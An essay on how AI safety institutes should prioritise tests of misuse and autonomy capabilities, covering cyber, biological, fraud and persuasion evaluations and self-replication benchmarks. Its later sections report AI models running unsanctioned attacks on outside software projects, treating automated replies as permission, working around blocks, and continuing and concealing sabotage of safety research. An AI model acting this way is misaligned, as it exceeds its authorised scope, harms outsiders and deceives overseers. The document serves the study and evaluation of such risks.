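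In a larger study, the top risks scored almost the same. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own, a procedure known as the Delphi method. On a severity scale from one to five, the top three risks tied at 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks, which formed a single category, a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

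A category that combines weapons and cyber risks doesn't help an institute choose between a weapons test and a cyber test. The experts may also have overestimated the danger. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask the experts how easy each risk would be to reduce. The experts' ranking changed with the question. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth when they named their greatest concerns, but twentieth by estimated severity.

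Taking cost into account also changes the order. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists which work on AI security was most important and which was most cost-effective. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, while a shared collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Standards for expert attack testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. That result calls for caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing, although they disclosed this and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

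Singapore sought agreement instead of using scores. In May 2026 it brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff from AI companies and government institutes, to update a list of priorities for AI safety research. The organisers based their draft on the International AI Safety Report and similar documents, then revised it over several rounds of comments. On cyber misuse, participants called for better threat models and harder tests of attack skills. On biology, they wanted more uplift studies and practical thresholds. On loss of control, they wanted tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

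The resulting document has broad support, but it doesn't show which of these should come first or what an institute should drop to make room for them. A process that looks for wide agreement isn't well suited to such choices. Cyber and weapons risks rank high in most of these exercises, whatever the method, so an institute would need a very good reason to leave either out. It has to rely on its own threat models for a more detailed ranking.

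### Objections to ranking

Institutes may rank a capability highly because it is easy to test. The 2025 survey shows how this can happen. Experts gave research on preventing a model from copying out its own weights 4.00 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, so it finished well below the leaders. An institute can limit the problem by ranking threats before it looks at which tests exist, and by considering cost only at the end. A serious threat with no usable test should stay on the list as a gap, and the next project may be to develop one. Some bias will remain, because a poor test is less likely to reveal anything.

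The estimates behind a ranking are weak, but an institute that refuses to write them down still has to choose, and it then relies on guesses that nobody can check. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. A rough estimate is often enough, because one test can stay ahead of the others across the whole plausible range.

That reply works less well for the most serious risks. In the invented example, the ranking depended on whether the virus test had more or less than a 0.5% chance of changing a decision, and few people can reliably tell one chance in 1,000 from one in 200. For these risks, an institute has good reason to keep a minimum level of testing regardless of the calculation, and to use the ranking to allocate the rest of its budget.

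The third objection is that a threat model can only include dangers somebody has thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests failed to catch a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The policies concentrated on categories fixed in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The review covered written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice. But government institutes start from similar lists, and better ranking can't help with a capability they leave out.

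### Looking for what is not on the list

UK AISI keeps its list of domains up to date through horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new risks. In its work on autonomous systems, it also sketches the argument a developer might use to show that its controls are sufficient, and looks for future capabilities that would make the argument fail. For example, if the argument depends on a second AI system spotting bad behaviour, the ability to deceive that system is a capability to test.

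Other signs come from outside the laboratory. On Reddit's ChatGPT forum, discussion of emotional dependence on AI rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. An institute that followed forums like this one, incident reports, and developers' data on how people use their models could have written a threat model much earlier.

Scanning still depends on somebody noticing a sign. Open-ended exploration means giving skilled people time with a new model and asking them to find something surprising, without a fixed list of tasks. The participants in Singapore wanted a faster version of this to screen broadly for unknown risks before each release. The value-of-information rule undervalues such work, because nobody can estimate the chance of changing a decision that nobody has thought of yet. Exploration would always rank below a well-defined test, so the institute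 has to set aside a share of its staff time for it before ranking anything else.

No formula gives the right share, but the institute can adjust it with experience. A team of ten might begin by giving one person's time to exploration and review the results after a year. If the institute has added several of the discoveries to the main ranking, the share is probably too small. If it has added none, it should try different explorers or methods before reducing the share, since the first explorers may have looked in the wrong places.

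## Which capabilities for misuse should be tested?

Cyberattacks, weapons, crime and manipulation each need their own tests, because the hardest step for someone with a harmful aim is different in each. The case for a government doing the testing is also much stronger for some than for others.

### Cyberattack

Few people can find and exploit a new weakness in well-maintained software, so a model that could do it would let ordinary criminals mount attacks that used to need a specialist.

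UK AISI tests these skills with "capture the flag" tasks. Each task contains a system with a weakness and a hidden piece of text, the flag, which the model can read only after breaking in. Software checks the flag, so nobody has to judge the answer. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. UK AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a human would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) used 70 of the 96 tasks to allow comparison with older results.

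| Level | Human who could typically do the task | Tasks (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job, such as a data analyst, but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | At least 10 years | 8 |

Officials can use the grades to judge roughly whose work a model could do. UK AISI's apprentice level corresponds to opportunistic criminals and the less skilled hackers for hire, and its practitioner level includes people who develop ransomware. A model that reaches only the apprentice level adds little to a gang that already employs a ransomware developer, but it could bring many more people up to apprentice level.

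UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models completed apprentice tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. UK AISI tested the first model that could complete even one expert task in 2025. Those figures soon went out of date. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert about eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a fairly low limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once UK AISI lifted the limit.

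These tasks test one skill at a time in a small, self-contained system, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model could attack a defended company. UK AISI uses cyber ranges to test whole attacks. Evaluators can also make the tasks harder by using real products. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to give the model 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

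| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. The table also shows that both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty people assign in graded tests is a poor guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model.

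Irregular also ran 22 smaller challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection; its predecessor scored 51%. Evasion may therefore be a bottleneck, and an institute choosing its next cyber test should look at it before writing another task about finding flaws.

Skilled help can raise these scores. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, without changing the model itself, and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. When a model fails to complete an attack, the institute's specialists can also give it one hint at the point where it got stuck and see whether it then finishes. If one hint is enough, a moderately skilled attacker could probably supply it, and the official score understates the danger.

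Even a good measure of capability leaves out much of what determines harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluators should also consider how attackers operate and what damage they would do. They found that the models of the time readily complied with requests but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks. Newer models are more accurate, but the argument still holds, particularly for cost, because a criminal who pays cents per attempt can afford to try thousands of targets. In UK AISI's July tests, on the tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

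People can also draw opposite conclusions from similar scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But the similar scores could just as easily mean that both models were dangerous.

There is a strong case for government testing here, even though private companies test the same skills. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both statements may be true, since a well-protected system need not be fully hardened, but a power company would prepare differently depending on which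 it relied on. Both also come from the developer or a company working with it. A government institute can check independently and pass the result to the agency that advises businesses on defence. It can probably leave most new single-skill tasks to private testers and concentrate on defended systems and open-weight models.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon needs knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill. A chatbot can't supply materials, but it can explain the science, write instructions and answer questions when an experiment fails. Institutes test these forms of help in roughly that order, starting with what the model knows and ending with what a person can do using the model.

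The most basic test is a set of knowledge questions. UK AISI has two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by December 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than those experts.

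On the next rung, the model writes a protocol, which is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. UK AISI scores protocols out of ten, and anything below five lacks at least one essential component. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute checked a selection of them in a real laboratory. It also asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54% with the model.)

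The third capability to test is troubleshooting. UK AISI asks models the kind of question that comes up when an experiment goes wrong, sometimes with a photograph. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on the written questions. Models first beat experts on the questions with photographs in mid-2025. This matters because a novice may not be able to describe what has gone wrong, but could photograph it.

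The highest level of testing is a supervised trial in which novices do the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Participants received safety training but no teaching in laboratory methods. Each worked alone to figure out how to do five general laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial.

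Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With only nine completions, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The models may have helped with parts of the work. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't transform what novices could do in eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit.

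Most specialists had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual result, at 30% and 40%.

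### Why a high quiz score need not mean real uplift

One reason is that people don't use models as well as they could. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts also tried. Yet the models often did better alone than novices did with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a picture might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

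Laboratory work also involves skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial suggests that even these are hard to pick up in eight weeks without a teacher, though a determined attacker could take longer.

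The models in the trial also often gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reports frequent errors in the models' conversations with participants, including recommending the wrong materials and the wrong method. It also gives an example of a 2026 model answering correctly where a mid-2025 model had been wrong. Bad advice is the most worrying explanation for the lack of uplift, because better models remove the problem without the novice having to learn anything. The 2025 result is therefore weak reassurance about the models of December 2026.

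### Which weapons tests are worth a government's money?

Models already beat experts on most biology quizzes, so another quiz adds little. A new trial would add much more, but a company can hardly fit one into a product release. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead it. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, to check whether evaluators are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. This would suit a government institute, which has no product to launch. Most of the costs are fixed, so once an institute has recruited participants, it can add another model fairly cheaply.

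Trials with novices leave out scientists, who already have laboratory skills, so a model might help them with quite different steps. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for biology research that it considered risky (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision. The public trials are also mainly about biology. Chemistry needs its own trials because obtaining controlled ingredients may hold an attacker back more than technique does.

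The government keeps much of its work in this field secret. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because a good test question with a correct answer could help an attacker. A full list of what each model gets right would also show attackers which model to use. The institute instead shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Members of its chemical and biological team need Developed Vetting, a demanding form of British security clearance, according to AISI's job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*.

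Secrecy makes the results hard to check. The AISI trends report says that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it doesn't give the numbers. The link could exist simply because hard-working people both ask more questions and do better experiments. In the Active Site trial, heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse. An institute could follow Active Site's example by publishing the design, group sizes and success rates for general laboratory tasks, while keeping the sensitive questions secret.

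Some subjects are easier to discuss in public. In October 2026, AISI published work on whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biological software from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original software offers less protection than its developers hope.

The case for government testing is strongest in this field because so much of the work needs classified knowledge. Most of the money should go to trials with people and to checking that cheaper tests still predict the results of those trials.

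### Fraud and other crime

Fraud is common, and much of it takes more patience than expertise. A romance fraudster may talk to a victim for weeks before asking for money. A model that could hold those conversations would let one criminal deceive many more people at once. It could also help the criminal research victims, create false identities and change tactics when a bank becomes suspicious.

UK AISI tested some of this help in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). It worked with police and policy experts to choose three crimes, which were romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives to trick employees into transferring money. Each scenario has versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. Each test has 12 prompts in a row,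 two for each of six stages from planning the crime to expanding it. In one set of prompts the user admits a criminal purpose, and in the other the user asks for the same information with an innocent excuse, such as preparing a presentation on security.

Another language model gave every response two scores from one to six, one for how directly a criminal could use it and one for how much information it added beyond a basic web search. Across 14 models and 20,088 scored responses, 88.5% got a one or a two for direct usefulness, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 67.5% scored that low for added information. Ready-to-use material or something more advanced appeared in 5.6% of responses, but in 22.5% of those from two open-weight models that other people had retrained to stop refusing. Including an innocent excuse in the request raised the average scores by 0.86 points for direct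 usefulness and 1.20 for added information.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes in its summary that safety training determines the risk and the model's level of capability does not. The data support the claim about safety training better than the claim about capability. Both retrained models were small, so the study doesn't show how much help a powerful model would give if it never refused. The models also only answered questions in a chat. To score five or six for usefulness, a response had to include a tool that could carry out part of the fraud, and very few did. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at working alone.

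The tests also had no comparison group, and experts instead estimated what a web search would have found. The tests used only text, although much of the reported AI-related fraud involves fake images or video. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists speed and the difficulty of detecting criminals among its reasons for concern, and a test of information can't measure either. Mai and colleagues mention an experiment that came closer to the real harm, in which AI-written phishing e-mails deceived 11% of older volunteers.

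A better next test would have an agent run a complete scam on a volunteer who has agreed to take part in fraud research, and compare it with a human fraudster following the same script. Measuring how much human time each conversation takes would show how many more scams a criminal could run with the agent. Voice should be tested too. UK AISI has made a start with RealityTest, a June 2026 benchmark that checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks, in text or speech and in five languages. A chatbot that denies being AI would be much more useful to a romance fraudster.

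The case for government testing is moderate. Police know how criminals work, and a private evaluator may not. But banks and telephone companies see the fraud as it happens and may notice a change in its volume before any laboratory test could detect it. UK AISI's question-based framework is cheap enough to run on each important new model, and on altered open-weight versions that never refuse requests. Expensive trials can wait until crime reports or the cheap tests show a change.

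### Manipulation of people

A safety institute should test how far a conversation with an AI model changes what somebody believes. Propaganda usually reaches many people with the same message, but a model can hold individual conversations with millions of people and adapt its argument to each of them, as a skilled canvasser does with one listener at a time.

UK AISI measured how persuasive models are in large experiments published in Science in December 2025. Participants discussed political issues with different models, and the researchers compared the change in their views with that of a control group. According to the AISI trends report, larger models were more persuasive, but further training specifically for persuasion had a greater effect than size. With that training, small open-source models could rival much larger ones. The most persuasive technique was to fill the conversation with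 checkable claims, which also made the models less accurate.

Given these results, an institute should test small models retrained for persuasion as well as the largest models as companies release them, because a political campaign could retrain a small model for its own use. It should also record whether a model's claims are accurate, along with how much they change people's opinions. A model that persuades people with true information may be helping them, and measuring only the change in opinion doesn't distinguish this from deception.

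Changing people's answers in an experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could change their votes. The participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas a campaign must first get voters to start one and keep talking. The potential audience is large. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, UK AISI found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But in the institute's randomised trials, chatbots and ordinary web searches increased belief in true information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost the same amount. People in those trials were looking for information, and the models weren't trying to persuade them. The institute says that other studies have reached different conclusions about misinformation.

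Tests of single conversations may also miss the influence of a long relationship. In another British survey by UK AISI, a third of the 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. When a companion chatbot service went down one day in June 2025, posts on its Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many users described anxiety or other symptoms of withdrawal. Someone this attached to a chatbot might be easier to influence than an experiment participant with no history with it. Testing that would take months, and it would need careful ethical review because researchers would have to avoid creating the dependence they wanted to study.

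Governments have less reason to test models for manipulation than for weapons capabilities, since universities can do this work too. But UK AISI has shown that a state body can do it on a large scale and publish it in a leading journal. One large experiment every year or two, run with a university, seems more useful than a small test of each new model. The EU AI Office has another reason to develop expertise in manipulation, because somebody has to judge the assessments companies make of it under the Code of Practice.

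### Frequent, moderate harms and rare, catastrophic ones

Reported romance fraud costs British victims about £106 million a year. A serious biological attack may not happen for decades, but it could kill far more people than fraud does. One way to compare them is by expected harm. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the median forecaster put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%, counting accidents as well as attacks. If a later trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would represent an expected loss of $4 billion.

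A small increase in a frequent harm can matter as much as a frightening change in a rare one. For example, if AI raised the annual cost of cybercrime by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year, based on the $500 billion estimate that Anterola and colleagues used.

But neither number is reliable. The middle half of the forecasts in Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Common crimes are also hard to count. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviewed 27 estimates and found that published figures run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, with some probably inflated by security companies with products to sell. One per cent of the damage could therefore be anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to a few hundred billion.

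A better reason to give rare catastrophes a large share of the testing budget is that society can learn from frequent harms while they are happening. If AI makes romance fraud more successful, people lose money, but victims report it, banks change their checks, and developers can adjust their models. Nobody can wait for several engineered outbreaks to find out whether models help people cause them, so a test in advance may be the only warning.

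Even so, a test for a catastrophic harm is of little use if it changes nobody's mind. In the survey, 65 people estimated outbreak risk again after learning the trial's result. Thirty of them kept the same estimate, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Another biology quiz would probably change estimates even less. An institute that spends its whole budget on tests for catastrophic harms would also have few chances to find out whether its tests predict real events.

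Cyber testing has an advantage because the skills that let a criminal break into small businesses every week could also contribute to an attack on a power grid or a hospital network. Police and security companies can investigate the frequent attacks and report which steps criminals used AI for. An institute can compare those reports with its test results and correct the tests before relying on them to judge the rarer danger.

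## Which capabilities for acting without human control should be tested?

An AI agent could do serious harm without anyone directing it at the time. AISI's research agenda describes two ways this could happen. Someone might start a system for a bad purpose and then lose control of it. For example, a criminal might use an agent to extort small firms, then find that it has rented its own servers, where the criminal can't switch it off. Or the system's aims might differ from those of the people running it. Even an agent that isn't hostile to them could do a lot of damage if it put its task ahead of almost everything else.

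### What an uncontrolled system would need

An institute should test self-replication, acquiring money and computing power, and long independent work, because a misbehaving agent would need all three to keep running after its operators tried to stop it. Operators can normally stop an agent by shutting down the computers it runs on. It keeps running only if there is a copy somewhere else, which requires its weights and a computer powerful enough to run them. To get that computer, the agent needs money or stolen access. It then has to keep the copy running for weeks without human help, dealing with failed payments and crashed servers.

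Automated AI research could weaken human control even if the models doing it never leave the developer's computers. AI companies increasingly use models in their own research, including safety research. If models did most of that work, the people in charge would understand less of it, and new models might arrive faster than anyone could test them. A flaw in one model could also carry over into the next.

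### Long tasks, money and self-replication

UK AISI tests how well models work independently by giving them software tasks, which it sorts by how long a human expert would need. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that would take an expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to AISI's Trends Report, and the tasks that models can complete have kept getting longer since.

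To test self-replication, the institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations published in spring 2025. The 11 evaluations it has tracked over time cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto a new computer, and staying there. In one task the agent must pass the identity checks that financial services require of new customers, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider.

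The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access.

A model with a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time if the stages were independent, so a 60% average doesn't mean that it would replicate itself in six attempts out of ten. Even a 13% success rate would be alarming in a system that could keep trying, because ten attempts would give it a 75% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures alerted nobody.

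UK AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to escape in the real world, because its tasks are simplified and a real escape would require several consecutive steps without anyone noticing. But the newest scores in the Trends Report date from the third quarter of 2025. Getting onto another computer and staying there takes some of the same skills as a network attack, and by the spring of 2026 models could complete a simulated network attack from start to finish. An institute should assume that current models score well above 60% until a new run shows otherwise. It should retest the two later stages first, since they were the bottleneck.

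Getting money may be even easier in practice than on the benchmark. UK AISI found that people increasingly let AI agents transfer cryptocurrency and other assets. An agent with that access could rent a server without first having to earn or steal money.

### Automated AI research

UK AISI's autonomy tests also include simplified AI research tasks, to give warning if AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was rated "Critical" for cybersecurity but did not reach even the lower "High" level for AI self-improvement.

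Before GPT-6 Astra's release, SecureBio gave agents published papers about AI models for biology and measured how well they could rebuild those models on their own. Across six tasks, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Rebuilding a published model is a much narrower task than inventing a new one, because somebody has already shown that the method works.

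Even a perfect score on such tasks wouldn't show how much faster research as a whole had become. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes up 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% as long, so research goes a little more than twice as fast. Most of the remaining time goes to parts of the project that AI hasn't sped up, such as choosing ideas and waiting for experiments to finish.

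An institute can test single research tasks itself, but only the developer knows how long its projects take now and how long similar ones took a year ago. The institute should ask for these project times when it asks for access to a model. A sharp speedup in whole projects matters more than a record score on any benchmark.

### Why ability is a poor guide

A dangerous ability is much weaker evidence of risk for autonomy than for misuse. People already want to attack hospitals, so a model's ability to help them is a warning in itself. The ability to self-replicate does no harm unless the model uses it, either because someone tells it to or unprompted. By December 2025, UK AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate, although their ability to do so had risen steeply.

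Businesses also pay for these abilities, because they want agents that can work alone all day, rent a server and install software on it. A threshold that restricted every model with those skills would restrict most useful agents. The institute therefore has to test propensity too, to learn which models stay within their instructions.

Propensity tests can't replace capability tests, however. A model that never misbehaves unprompted may still follow a criminal's instruction to copy itself.

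### Simulating unsanctioned action

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a propensity test modelled on real incidents in which agents attacked outside targets after being asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet connection seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every website and computer, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. OpenAI's cyber filters were off because UK AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

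In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, on a smaller set of tests, never did (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In a typical run, GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code for the project and invented identities to submit it. It asked for permission first 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies telling it to use its best judgement. In some cases it treated such a reply as permission, even after noting that no human had written it.

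Clearer instructions prevented most attacks, but not all of them. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, UK AISI told the model more plainly that anything not on its list of targets was out of bounds, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. OpenAI's system card, which came out earlier in September, gives lower figures for UK AISI's test, with 60 attacks in 499 runs, and 2 in 500 once the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. These rates differ too much to treat any of them as the model's natural rate of misbehaviour.

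OpenAI's own tests seem to support the opposite conclusion. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol (more reliable at acting as its developers intend) and better at staying within its authorised scope. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found large improvements on one of its tests.

| Unwanted behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
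|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an outside software project during a cyber challenge | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacking a planted, off-limits target during a very hard cyber challenge | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or block in an office task | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Causing harm such as a data leak or unauthorised payment in an office task | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsifying data in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

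The results in the top two rows are hard to reconcile, because both tests tempt a model to attack something outside its task when the task is too hard. OpenAI put its forbidden target in the equipment that ran the test. It designed the test after a real incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved while working on similar problems. OpenAI says it didn't train GPT-6 Astra on this trap, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The model may have learned to leave test equipment alone but not strangers' projects. It may also have found one test easier to recognise as a simulation.

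An institute needs several scenarios to measure a model's propensity for each kind of misbehaviour, and it should write some of them without the developer's help. It also needs enough time to test the model. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

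### Would a model sabotage safety research?

If an AI sabotages the safety research a company relies on it to do, later models could be less safe in ways that are hard to detect. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, tests four Claude models for this behaviour. Each model played a research agent inside an AI company and carried out a whole task without human help. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether the research threatened the model's continued operation. Language models then searched the records for sabotage, and people reviewed the cases they flagged.

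None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. The two newest, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, also almost never refused to help, whereas models had often refused in UK AISI's earlier tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). UK AISI later ran its test for unprompted sabotage on GPT-6 Astra and again found none.

The institute also tested what a model does when it takes over a task that another model has already begun to sabotage. A good model would point out the problem and fix it.

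| Model | Cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued, it often hid what it was doing. In 65% of those cases it discussed sabotage in its private reasoning but handed over work that looked innocent, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why.

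The unprompted test gives more direct evidence, because a model in ordinary use may never be given half-finished sabotage to continue. But companies run several models on the same project, and one could continue sabotage that another started. Neither test would necessarily catch a model that put less effort into safety research, since deliberately poor work looks much like an honest failure. All four models could also distinguish the scenarios from real use when UK AISI asked them to.

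### How much priority should this testing have?

The strongest reason to give these capabilities high priority is that some failures would be permanent. If a system had copied itself widely and could pay for its own computers, there might be no chance to learn from the first case, as with an engineered outbreak. UK AISI considers this worst case uncertain but severe enough to need close attention.

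The incidents of 2026 are a better reason to test these capabilities than severity alone, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. UK AISI also cites incidents involving models from OpenAI and Meta.

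A sceptic could point out that the incidents in these two reports happened during hacking tests, with the usual cyber safeguards off. In the four Anthropic cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only about 9.2 million of them showed possible signs of internet access, which makes the result less reassuring, but it still suggests that such incidents were rare.

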